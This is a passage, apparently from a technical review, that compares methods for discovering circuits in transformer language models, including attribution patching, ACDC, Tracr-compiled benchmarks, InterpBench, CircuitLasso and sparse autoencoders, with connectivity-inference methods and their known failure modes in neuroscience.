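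$$L(\text{edge patched}) - L(\text{clean}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

For example, if an edge's value falls from 2 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated change in the logit difference is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. The values come from one run on each prompt, and the gradients for the whole graph come from one backward pass. EAP then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top $k$.

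This method can't use ACDC's output measure, the KL divergence from the intact model. Before any patch, that divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues use task-specific measures instead.

An edge that matters can also have a gradient of zero at its clean value. Suppose the output measure rises one for one with an edge's value up to 1 and then stays flat. If the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0, patching the edge lowers the measure by 1. But the curve is flat at 3, so EAP scores the edge zero.

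The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, takes the average of the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean values. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score that Seth and colleagues give amounts to

$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_m}{m}$$

where $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{corr}}$ are the activations of $u$ on the two prompts, and $m$ is the number of points. Each $g_k$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activation of $v$, taken $k/m$ of the way from its corrupted value to its clean one. In the example above, ten points would fall at 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3. The gradient is 1 at three of them and 0 at the other seven, so the average is 0.3 and the score is 0.9, close to the true effect of 1. The price is more gradient calculations for each pair of prompts.

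### Learning a mask

A different approach treats the circuit as something to train. Subnetwork Probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted from earlier work on language models, gives each component a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 the component keeps its clean activation, at 0 it takes the corrupted one, and in between it gets a mixture. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the mask to reduce

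$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{full model} \,\|\, \text{masked model}) + \lambda \times (\text{amount of the model kept})$$

At the end, the method rounds every mask value to 0 or 1. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. The edge-wise version puts the mask on edges instead of components.

ACDC's τ, EAP's $k$ and the mask's λ all control how many edges the method returns. Researchers vary them to trace an ROC curve, but anyone who wants a single circuit has to pick one value.

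### Compiling a program into weights

Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC, and Syed and colleagues scored EAP, mainly against circuits that other researchers had found by hand. EAP had a larger area under the ROC curve than ACDC on two of three tasks. But Conmy and colleagues warn that hand-found circuits, such as the 1,041-edge circuit for naming indirect objects in GPT-2 small, probably include edges that do nothing and leave out some that matter. If a method finds a real edge that the researchers missed, that edge counts as a false positive.

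Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler from Google DeepMind, provides a more reliable answer key. It builds transformers from programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do. One example program, `frac_prevs`, calculates the fraction of the tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", the correct output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

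The program has two operations. The first, `is_x`, marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't. The second takes the average of those marks over all positions up to the current one. Tracr turns this into a transformer in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, in which the tokens feed `is_x` and `is_x` feeds the average.
2. It lists the values that each operation can produce. For `is_x` these are 0 and 1. With inputs of at most three tokens, the average can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
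3. It translates each operation into a component. An MLP block can compute `is_x`, because that needs only one position at a time. The average needs several positions, so it becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the components to layers. Each layer has attention first and an MLP block second, so `is_x` goes into the MLP block of layer 1 and the average into the attention of layer 2. The attention in layer 1 and the MLP block in layer 2 have nothing to do.
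5. It gives every variable its own space in the residual stream. The stream has 14 dimensions here: 12 for the input, one for `is_x` and one for the answer.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The program determines the correct circuit. The input feeds the first MLP block, that block feeds the head in layer 2, and the head writes the answer. The head also reads the input directly to set which positions it attends to. Any edge to or from the two idle components is outside the circuit.

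Even when the true circuit is known, a method's score can depend on the kind of patch it uses. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a compiled model that does this same calculation and on another that reverses a list. ACDC did badly on both when it patched in values from corrupted prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when it patched in zeros. One likely reason is that two prompts of the same length have identical position information. Swapping that information between them changes nothing, even if a head needs it, whereas setting it to zero removes it.

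### Training a new transformer around the circuit

Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, so it poorly represents a trained model. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore use the compiled model as a specification and train a new transformer to follow it, a procedure they call strict interchange intervention training.

The team also put `frac_prevs` through this second stage. They first assigned each part of the program's circuit to a part of the new transformer, with `is_x` going to the first MLP block and the average to one randomly chosen head in layer 2. The new transformers have up to four heads per layer, so a two-layer model can have seven other heads and a second MLP block, all outside the circuit.

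Training then uses pairs of inputs, called the base and the source. Take "x a c x" as the base and "a x x x" as the source. The new transformer has to pass three tests:

| Test on the base input | Required output |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Give the first MLP block its activation from the source | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 |
| Give a component outside the circuit its activation from the source | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

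The middle row is what the compiled model produces when `is_x` takes its values from the source. The new transformer must match this output, which keeps it from bypassing the MLP block. If the head in layer 2 learned to read the tokens directly and ignore the MLP block, the transformer would still give the right answer on ordinary inputs, but it would fail the test because swapping the MLP block would leave the output unchanged.

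In general, let $\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of model $M$ on base $b$ when part $V$ takes its activation from source $s$. Training reduces the sum over many pairs of

$$\text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big)$$

where $M^H$ is the compiled model, $M^L$ is the new transformer, and $\Pi(V^H)$ is the part of the new transformer assigned to $V^H$. The strict version adds a second loss for each part $V^L$ outside the circuit, with $y_b$ as the correct output for the base:

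$$\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big)$$

An older form of the training lacked this second loss and never intervened on the spare components. Suppose a model is meant to compute $3x + 2$, and one spare component adds $x$ while another subtracts it. The two cancel in every test of the assigned parts, so the model passes. But swapping only one of them changes the output, so the model isn't using the specified circuit alone.

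Gupta and colleagues trained their models until they passed all the swap tests on held-out inputs. They then swapped one component at a time and counted how often the output changed. Components in the circuit had large effects, and the others had very little effect. In models trained with the older method, several components outside the circuit also changed the output often when swapped.

The match isn't perfect. The strict loss still lets a component outside the circuit add a constant, and when the team set components to zero, some of those outside the circuit affected the output. The team accepts that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but notes that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

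The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 transformers. The circuits for 85 of them come from programs compiled with Tracr, and the last follows a simplified version of the hand-made circuit for naming indirect objects. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried the same training on 30 further programs and got only eight usable models. In 21 cases the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile.

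### The first scores on InterpBench

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared how well five methods identified circuit edges in 16 of the models, measured by the area under the ROC curve (edge AUROC). ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004), with an effect size of 0.74. This is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score, counting ties as half. Earlier tests on hand-made circuits had not shown a clear difference between these two methods.

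Plain EAP did poorly, although it had looked better than ACDC against hand-made circuits. The team found very small gradients in its models, possibly because it had trained them to perfect accuracy. Small gradients would hurt EAP and Subnetwork Probing more than ACDC, which doesn't use gradients, so EAP's low score may partly reflect how the team trained the models.

### The 2026 reruns

In 2026, Tan and colleagues reran the same five methods alongside a new one, Graph Circuit Learning. ACDC and the others start from scratch on every model, whereas Graph Circuit Learning trains on models whose circuits are known and then scores the edges of a model it hasn't seen. It uses a graph neural network, in which related edges exchange information (called message passing) before the network scores them.

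A method that trains on some circuits needs a test set without near-copies of them, so the team first looked for duplicates. They found that 48 of the InterpBench models had the same circuit as one of eight others, so an average over the whole collection would count a few circuits many times. They removed the duplicates, a defective model, and two others too similar to the test cases, then trained on 25 cases and tested on 16, including some of the newly made models.

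Graph Circuit Learning had a median edge AUROC of 0.946 on the 16 test cases, against 0.926 without message passing. Each figure varied by about 0.014 across training seeds, so this gap alone is weak evidence that message passing helps. EAP-IG had the highest median in this comparison. A method adapted from PGExplainer, which trains a small network to produce a mask for each model, came second with 0.950. Graph Circuit Learning came third, even though it was the only method trained on correct answers.

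These scores came from circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The team also calculated the AUROC using every available threshold, and ACDC ranked first. The table below gives those medians, along with measures that depend more on the top of each ranking. Average precision summarises precision across circuit sizes, and the table gives its mean over the 16 cases. The last two columns give the median precision and recall (the true positive rate) when a method may return no more edges than the true circuit has.

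| Method | AUROC, all thresholds | Average precision | Precision at true size | Recall at true size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.581 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.615 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.487 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.945 | 0.489 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| PGExplainer, adapted | 0.887 | 0.553 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| Graph Circuit Learning, no message passing | 0.858 | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.300 |
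| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 0.855 | 0.509 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Subnetwork Probing on components | 0.848 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

The team selected a different version of Graph Circuit Learning for the AUROC column than for the other columns. Message passing makes a larger difference in every column here than in the headline comparison (0.946 against 0.926), so the case for it is stronger than that comparison suggests.

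ACDC and EAP-IG perform best, as they did in 2024. Plain EAP now looks much stronger. Its median AUROC is 0.960 but its mean is only 0.896, so it seems to do well on most models and badly on a few. The test cases differ from those used in 2024, which could account for some of the change.

ACDC's AUROC of 0.979 is close to the maximum of 1, but when limited to the number of edges in the true circuit, it found only 56% of the true edges in the median case. Both figures can hold because true edges are rare, as in the sparse neural network described earlier. The median test model has 262 edges, and the true circuit typically makes up about 5.7% of a model's edges, or about 15 edges in a model of that size. Suppose a method ranks seven false edges first, then all 15 true ones, then the remaining 240 false ones. Its AUROC is 240/247, or 0.97. But only eight of its top 15 edges are true, so precision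 and recall are both 0.53, and nearly half of the recovered circuit is wrong.

### Missed edges and invented ones

On InterpBench, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that most of the methods' errors were real edges they missed. Neuroscientists worry a great deal about the opposite error, inferring a link that doesn't exist, for example between two regions that are strongly correlated only because they share an input.

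Their own method, CircuitLasso, makes no interventions. It records activations on many prompts and fits a linear regression that predicts each activation from those earlier in the model, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. The order of the layers fixes the direction of every edge. The method is closer to the regularised partial correlation used in neuroscience than to an experiment, and it relies on statistical assumptions that transformers satisfy only approximately.

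Yin and colleagues compared it with EAP and EAP-IG on the 16 main models and the indirect-object model. They counted the edges that each method missed or invented. CircuitLasso made 3.16 errors per model on average, against 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16 seconds per model, compared with 49 for EAP-IG and 34 for EAP. A nonlinear version made slightly fewer errors, 2.84, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. The per-model breakdown for the 16 main models is as follows:

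| Method | Missed edges per model | Invented edges per model | Missed edges as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 81% |
| EAP-IG | 1.65 | 0.54 | 75% |
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 72% |

These percentages depend heavily on how many edges each method returned. For any inferred network,

$$\text{missed edges} - \text{invented edges} = \text{edges in the true circuit} - \text{edges returned}$$

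A method that returns fewer edges than the true circuit contains must miss more edges than it wrongly includes, however well it ranks them. If it returns exactly the right number, the two kinds of error are equal. The 16 true circuits have 53 edges in total. Based on the per-model results, CircuitLasso returned about 30 edges in total, EAP about 31 and EAP-IG about 35, so all three necessarily missed more edges than they wrongly included.

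In CircuitLasso, the penalty on nonzero weights encourages this caution. EAP and EAP-IG only rank edges, so their caution must come from the cut-off the team chose. The description of CircuitLasso's procedure gives no cut-off for turning the fitted weights into a circuit. Yin and colleagues argue that an invented edge usually does more harm than a missed one, which would justify a strict cut-off, but other researchers might prefer an invented edge to a missed one.

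The circuits are also tiny. Nine of the 16 have only two edges. In all three trials on each of these nine, EAP-IG found one edge, missed the other and returned no false edges. This consistency looks more like the effect of a fixed rule than of noise in the scores.

In Tan and colleagues' results, EAP-IG can miss true edges or include false ones, depending on how many edges it is allowed to keep. When it may keep 2% of a model's edges, its median recall is 0.5, so it typically misses half the true circuit. At 10%, its median recall is 1 and its median precision is 0.29, so it typically finds the whole circuit, but about seven in ten of the edges it returns are false.

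Even in Yin and colleagues' comparison, about a quarter of the edges that CircuitLasso and EAP-IG returned were false, as were about 44% of those that EAP returned.

Thresholds matter in the same way in neuroscience. In the crab circuit, for example, every possible link passed the significance test. Part of the contrast between the two fields therefore comes from where researchers set the threshold.

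Another part is real, because no threshold helps when a shared input makes a false link rank above a true one. Patching an edge avoids this error, because changing the edge has no effect if the receiving component doesn't use what it carries. CircuitLasso lacks that protection but still reports few false edges, which suggests that fitting all the earlier activations together removes much of the problem in these small models, where it can record every component.

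### Scoring circuits in ordinary language models

When a model learns its own algorithm from text, there is no known program to check a discovered circuit against. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores circuits in such models by whether they reproduce the model's behaviour. It has a public test set for developing methods, a private one for ranking them, and an online leaderboard. A separate track tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

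The circuit track measures faithfulness. Everything outside the circuit takes its corrupted value, and the score shows how much of the original performance remains. If $m$ is the measure of performance,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

In the earlier example of "Anna" and "Peter", the logit difference was 3 for the full model on the clean prompt and −3 with everything swapped. A circuit that kept the difference at 1.8 would have a faithfulness of 4.8/6, or 0.8.

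Because the score depends on circuit size, the benchmark measures faithfulness at several sizes and plots a curve. It then reports two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

The CPR and CMD can disagree when a circuit outperforms the full model. This can happen because some components work against the correct answer, and Conmy and colleagues found that discovery methods tend to leave these out. Omitting them pushes faithfulness above 1, which improves the CPR but worsens the CMD.

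Researchers entered new methods in a competition built on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that circuit discovery worked particularly well when entrants combined the results of several methods or filtered out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable.

Tan and colleagues also calculated both areas on their 16 test models, where the true circuits are known. ACDC had the highest CPR, at 0.956, followed by edge-wise Subnetwork Probing at 0.952 and EAP-IG at 0.945. But Subnetwork Probing was well behind at recovering the true edges, with an average precision of 0.509, compared with 0.581 for ACDC and 0.615 for EAP-IG. Graph Circuit Learning had nearly the same average precision as Subnetwork Probing, 0.489, but a CPR of only 0.820. Subnetwork Probing trains its mask to preserve the model's output, which is close to what the CPR measures,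 while Graph Circuit Learning trains on the edges themselves. A set of edges can preserve the model's behaviour without being the true circuit, so a method's rank on the MIB leaderboard doesn't show how many of its edges belong to that circuit.

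## Errors from choosing the wrong units

Circuit inference starts from a list of units, and most validation tests supply a correct list. In most NetSim simulations, each recorded signal comes from one region of the true network. On InterpBench, discovery methods search among the same heads and MLP blocks that its designers used to build the circuit. Researchers who study a real brain or an ordinary language model must choose their own units. If they choose badly, even a method that infers links perfectly can return a misleading network.

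### Leaking and diluted signals in NetSim

Two NetSim simulations use badly drawn regions in the ten-region network, which has 11 true links. In the first, each region's signal contains a small amount of one other region's signal. The designers picked the other region at random and kept the same choice for all 50 subjects. This imitates a misplaced boundary that puts part of one region inside another. In the second, each signal contains unrelated activity taken from a different subject. This imitates a boundary that includes tissue from outside the network.

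*Network modelling methods for FMRI* calls inaccurate regions "extremely damaging" and their effect the most striking result among the faults tested. It recommends great caution with networks whose regions come from a structural atlas, which divides the brain by anatomy.

A later rerun by Ji and colleagues shows the kind of damage the two faults do. They joined the recordings of all 50 subjects, giving 10,000 time points, and ran 11 algorithms on them. The table gives the number of false links each algorithm returned, out of 34 pairs of regions with no true link. The last column gives each algorithm's precision when signals leaked between regions.

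| Algorithm | Clean signals | Leaks between regions | Unrelated activity | Precision with leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0 | 2 | 0 | 75% |
| CPC | 0 | 7 | 0 | 61% |
| CCD | 0 | 7 | 0 | 61% |
| FCI | 0 | 7 | 0 | 61% |
| GES | 0 | 9 | 0 | 55% |
| IMaGES | 0 | 9 | 0 | 55% |
| LiNGAM | 1 | 11 | 0 | 50% |
| Generalised synchronisation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 65% |
| Patel's measures | 0 | 5 | 0 | 69% |
| Granger causality | 0 | 4 | 0 | 73% |
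| AIAEC (the team's own, average of ten runs) | 0 | 5.6 | 0 | 66% |

The algorithms made almost no false links with clean signals, so a shortage of data can't explain the false links that appeared with leaks. GES and IMaGES each returned nine false links even after the team raised the penalty on extra links from 1 to 6. Ten of the 11 algorithms still found every true link, but PC found six, down from ten.

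These figures don't show how much the performance of the original 38 methods fell, because NetSim's designers analysed one subject at a time and scored the results differently. In the rerun, a five-region network with one strong outside input produced about as many false links per true link as leaks did, so leaks were among the worst faults for these algorithms but not clearly the worst.

### Why the mixture matters

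Suppose regions A and D are unrelated, but a fifth of the variance in the recorded signal for A comes from D. That signal then correlates with D at √0.2, or about 0.45. In a network where real links have correlations of about 0.4, this false link would rank above them. Partial correlation can't remove it, because no third region accounts for it.

Each of the ten regions receives one leak, and about three quarters of all pairs have no true link. If the designers were equally likely to pick any region, the leaks alone should create about seven false links, which is also the median in the table.

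Unrelated activity mostly weakens the correlations. If it makes up a fifth of the variance of every signal, a correlation of 0.4 falls to 0.32 and the others shrink in proportion, so their order stays the same. This probably explains why the second fault did no visible harm in the rerun.

With stronger links, however, unrelated activity can also create a false one. In the earlier chain from A through B to C, where neighbours correlate at 0.8, partial correlation removed the false link between A and C. Now let half the variance of the recorded B come from unrelated activity. Its correlations with A and C fall to 0.8 × √0.5, or about 0.57, while the correlation between A and C stays at 0.64. The partial correlation becomes

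$$r_{AC\cdot B} = \frac{0.64 - 0.32}{1 - 0.32} \approx 0.47$$

Subtracting the recorded B removes only half of what A and C share. The partial correlations for the two real links also fall, from 0.62 to 0.32, so the false link now ranks first, and any threshold that keeps the real links also keeps the false one.

If neighbours correlate at $r$ and a fraction $f$ of the variance of the recorded B is unrelated activity, the false value is

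$$r_{AC\cdot B} = \frac{r^2 f}{1 - r^2(1-f)}$$

With $r$ at 0.4 and $f$ still at one half, this gives only 0.09, compared with 0.25 for each real link. A test on weak links can therefore make a diluted signal look harmless even though it would cause serious errors in a strongly coupled network.

### Drawing regions in real brains

Neuroscientists can define regions from the scans themselves. The 2013 review by Smith and colleagues describes two common methods. One groups neighbouring points in the brain whose signals are similar. The other, independent component analysis, gives each region a map of weights and allows the maps to overlap. The FSL Course slides advise avoiding anatomical atlases where possible, because these usually come from a small number of people and match functional boundaries poorly.

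Even a good average map of brain regions can fit an individual poorly, because cortical folds vary between people, and so does the position of functional regions relative to the folds. Smith and colleagues compared methods of aligning brains by correlating the networks of pairs of unrelated people. The average correlation was 0.618 when their own method used folding alone, and 0.649 when it also used maps of myelin and resting activity. They caution that greater similarity doesn't prove better alignment, since a method that forced everyone towards the same network would also produce it.

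The remaining misalignment could affect comparisons between people. According to *The relationship between spatial configuration and functional connectivity of brain regions*, researchers don't know how much of the measured variation in connectivity reflects real coupling and how much reflects differences in the location or shape of regions. The paper's simulations gave similar results with full and partial correlation, so changing the connectivity measure doesn't solve the problem.

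The follow-up, *The relationship between spatial configuration and functional connectivity of brain regions revisited*, found that misalignment probably contributes little when researchers align the cortical surfaces and then estimate each region's map separately for each person. It then examined another possible cause, the assumption that regions don't overlap. Many methods assign each point in the brain to a single region, though the point may belong to more than one.

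Drawing the regions too finely causes the opposite error. Suppose X and Y correlate at 0.8, and a detailed map splits Y into two halves whose signals correlate with each other at 0.95. If each half is Y plus a little separate noise, the partial correlation between X and either half, given the other half, is only about 0.2. Each half accounts for most of what the other shares with X, so the analysis can miss a real link. The FSL slides list this as a cause of false negatives.

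### Neurons and heads with several functions

A model's code defines the exact boundaries of its neurons and attention heads, but these may still be the wrong units for explaining what the model computes. Yin and colleagues describe individual neurons as polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

Suppose an attention head copies names and also matches closing brackets to opening ones. Component A supplies the names and C uses them, while D supplies the brackets and E uses them. A graph of whole components correctly shows edges from A and D into the head, and from the head to C and E. These edges form four paths through the head, but only the paths from A to C and from D to E carry information from start to finish. A reader could wrongly conclude from the graph that A affects E.

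Patching a whole head that handles both names and brackets would swap both functions at once. A researcher can avoid this by using two prompts that differ only in the names they contain, since the bracket information is then the same in both runs. But the researcher must know or guess what the other function is.

The comparison with NetSim is imperfect because NetSim mixed the signals during measurement, after the simulated regions had acted on each other. In a transformer, the mixture is part of the computation, and a researcher can record it exactly. The false link in the chain above doesn't arise if A influences C only through one neuron and the relations are linear, because subtracting that neuron's activation removes the whole correlation between A and C, even if the neuron has many functions.

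### Redrawing the units

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that models represent more features than they have neurons. For example, a model could store three features in two neurons by giving them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron would respond to all three features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate directions. It is a small network that converts an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, then reconstructs the original from it. Yin and colleagues give its equations as

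$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and often sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ plus a penalty that keeps most entries of $z$ at or near zero. The entries of $z$ are the new units. Researchers call them features and call the set of them a dictionary.

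In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder could have one unit for each direction. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the activation is (1, 0). The three units take the values 1, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. If the second and third features are both active, the activation is (−1, 0) and the units take the values 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The reconstruction is (−0.5, 0), half the actual activation. The method works best when few features are active together.

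A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing an activation. It therefore replaces a step of the computation, which makes it easier to trace how features in one layer affect those in the next.

The new dictionaries are so large that testing each link between their features with its own patch is impractical. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each for the Qwen-3 language models. Two such dictionaries have about 27 billion possible links between them, compared with about 32,000 edges in ACDC's whole graph of GPT-2 small. Yin and colleagues therefore extended CircuitLasso to dictionary features.

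Anthropic introduced another approach, the attribution graph, in 2025. Its researchers replaced a model's MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then traced how features affected one another on a single prompt, holding the attention patterns fixed. With this setup, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so they could calculate each edge from the source feature's activation and the weights connecting the two features, and remove the weakest edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that ordinary transcoders, with one dictionary per layer, also work for finding circuits.

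These graphs replace neurons with new units but keep attention heads as units. Fixed attention patterns show where a head moved information on a given prompt, but not why it attended there. The graph therefore treats a head with several functions as a single mechanism and leaves it unexplained.

### Dictionary size and missing activity

The features depend partly on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have a single feature for sport, while a larger one has separate features for football, tennis and swimming. In an early Anthropic study of a one-layer model, a single feature for base64 text, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into several more specific ones as the dictionary grew. Shrinking a dictionary can merge distinct concepts into one feature, which is the problem the dictionary was meant to solve.

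Splitting a feature can also hide a link. Suppose the sport feature changes a later feature by 0.9 on average over a set of sport prompts. If three narrower features replace it and each is active on a third of the prompts, each has an average effect of 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the original link and drop all three replacements. A graph of a single prompt avoids this error because it doesn't average over prompts, but its units still depend on the dictionary.

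Hu and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoder features aren't a unique way to divide up a model's activity. They also cite a 2026 finding that individual features may vary between independently trained autoencoders while the subspaces they occupy remain reproducible. Two researchers could therefore draw different graphs of the same computation. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. They note a similar issue in the prefrontal cortex, where researchers can still read task variables from a population of neurons after excluding the neurons that individually respond to those variables.

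Reconstruction error is a separate problem. Anthropic's researchers replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, and the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. When they build an attribution graph, they add the missing activity back as error nodes so that the graph matches the original model on the prompt they are tracing. An error node has edges to later features but no incoming edges, because the transcoder does not explain what produced the error.

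Small gaps can compound over several layers. Suppose, for illustration, that features account for 60% of the input to each unit and error nodes supply the other 40%. Tracing back one step then explains 60% of the input, two steps explain 36%, and three explain about 22%. A graph can therefore match the output exactly and still leave most of a long computation unexplained.

Reconstruction error can also bring back the false link from the chain. Suppose A influences C only through B, with correlations of 0.8 between neighbours, and the dictionary's feature for B correlates with the true B at 0.71. If the feature's errors are unrelated to A and C, controlling for that feature leaves the same partial correlation of 0.47 between A and C. This matters most for methods that infer links from recorded features. Yin and colleagues list reconstruction error among the reasons the usual causal assumptions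 hold only approximately for their regression.

Patching features gives some protection against false links but can miss real ones. If a researcher changes the feature for B and leaves the error unchanged, the part of B's influence that runs through the error won't appear in the result.

### Tests that score the units

Most tests on models with known circuits can't detect these problems, because they supply the right units along with the correct circuit. Yin and colleagues report error counts on InterpBench only for model components. For SAE features, they give a case study and show that the resulting circuits help with a practical task. This is evidence that the features are useful, but not that the links between them are correct.

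*Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a test model whose correct units are known. Each MLP block outputs the sum of a few vectors, one for each active neuron. An SAE or a transcoder should recover those vectors. The test pairs each true vector with the closest one in the learned dictionary and measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

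The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and the average cosine similarity of its vectors to the true ones was 52.6% higher. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the SAE's average was at most about 0.66, which corresponds to an angle of 49 degrees. The SAE's vectors were therefore far from the true directions, even though these were the units it was meant to find.

The score uses the best match for each true vector, so it doesn't penalise a dictionary for containing many extra features that match nothing. The true units are also individual neurons, active a few at a time, whereas dictionaries are used mainly because a neuron in an ordinary model may serve several functions. A method that passes this test may therefore still fail on an ordinary model, though failing the test would count against the method.

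In some models, neurons may be reasonable units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". Hu and colleagues cite work that found individual neurons with understandable roles and changed a network's behaviour by manipulating them.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's track for locating variables tests units in ordinary language models. Researchers specify a variable that the model might use, such as the carried digit in an addition, and use a method to propose where the model stores it. They then swap that part of the activation between prompts to see whether the answer changes as predicted. SAE features did no better than raw neurons. Directions trained to find the specified variable did best, but training them requires knowing which variable to look for.

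Both tests score the units themselves but don't measure how many false edges a bad unit adds to a circuit. NetSim tested this effect in brain networks by letting signals leak between units. A researcher could run a similar test with InterpBench by mixing the recorded outputs of two components in known proportions, giving a method such as CircuitLasso the mixtures in place of the originals, and counting the extra edges it returns.

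## Test circuits that do not behave like natural ones

A known circuit is a useful test only if it behaves like the circuits researchers want to study. A method can recover the wiring of a simulated network but fail on real neurons with the same wiring, because those neurons fire in a different pattern. This happened with the crab circuit described earlier, in which three units called PD, LP and PY fire in turn.

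Physiologists first worked out the circuit's wiring in lobsters, by recording from inside the neurons and deleting individual cells. The core of the circuit is the same in crabs. PD belongs to a pacemaker group that bursts rhythmically on its own. It inhibits LP and PY, which fire on the rebound as the inhibition wears off. All the chemical synapses are inhibitory, and none run from PY to PD.

### A false link in four animals

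Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, analysed recordings from four crabs. They converted the spikes into smooth firing rates, used 3 to 10 seconds of data from each animal, and included the previous 400 milliseconds of activity, about 40% of a cycle, in the analysis. In all four animals, Granger causality returned the ring of three links described earlier. The false link, from PY to PD, was significant by the same test as the two that match real synapses.

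PY inhibits LP, and LP inhibits PD, so the false link could in principle have been indirect. Kispersky's team rejected this explanation because 400 milliseconds is too short for the analysis to detect the two-step route.

To find the cause, they tried the method on artificial data, starting with very simple signals. It found the link and its direction in pairs of noise signals in which one followed the other by 200 milliseconds, even when the correlation was only 20%, positive or negative. It also found all three links between three model neurons that inhibited each other in a ring. They then gave the same model neurons the crab's wiring and made them fire irregularly, about 2.5 times a second. The method found four of the five real links and narrowly missed the fifth, from PD to PY (P = 0.06). It correctly found no link from PY to PD (P = 0.33).

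In the last test, Granger causality didn't track the strength of the synapses, although a researcher who had run only the earlier tests would have concluded that it works on this circuit. The last test used 84 detailed models that produce a rhythm like the crab's. They came from 12 networks, each simulated at seven temperatures, so they are not 84 independent cases. For the five real connections, $r^2$ ranged from 0.00 to 0.05, which means that synaptic strength accounted for at most 5% of the variation in the Granger causality estimates.

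The PY-to-PD synapse had zero strength in every model, but in many models its estimated value was similar to those of the real links. The estimate averaged 0.22 in the 29 models with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in the 55 with an abnormal one (P = 0.0044). This difference supports but doesn't prove the idea that a regular rhythm creates the false link. The link was weaker in the abnormal models but didn't disappear, and the irregular network that passed the test had simpler neurons as well as a different firing pattern.

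### How a fixed firing order creates a link

Suppose a cycle lasts one second, PD fires for the first 0.2 seconds, and PY fires from 0.6 to 0.9 seconds. The analysis uses the previous 0.4 seconds to predict PD's firing. At both 0.65 and 0.98 seconds, PD has been silent for that whole window, so its own past looks identical, although its next burst is 0.35 seconds away from the first moment and 0.02 seconds away from the second.

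PY's past distinguishes the two moments, because PY has finished its burst by 0.98 seconds. Adding PY therefore improves the prediction, and the Granger causality from PY to PD is above zero, even though PD would have fired at the same time without PY. If the neurons fired irregularly, a burst in PY would give little information about when PD would fire next, and PY would improve the prediction only if it really influenced PD.

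A longer window would remove the false link, but it would also remove the real ones. Kispersky and colleagues point out that once the window covers a full cycle, each neuron's past activity predicts its own future so well that data from other neurons can't improve the prediction.

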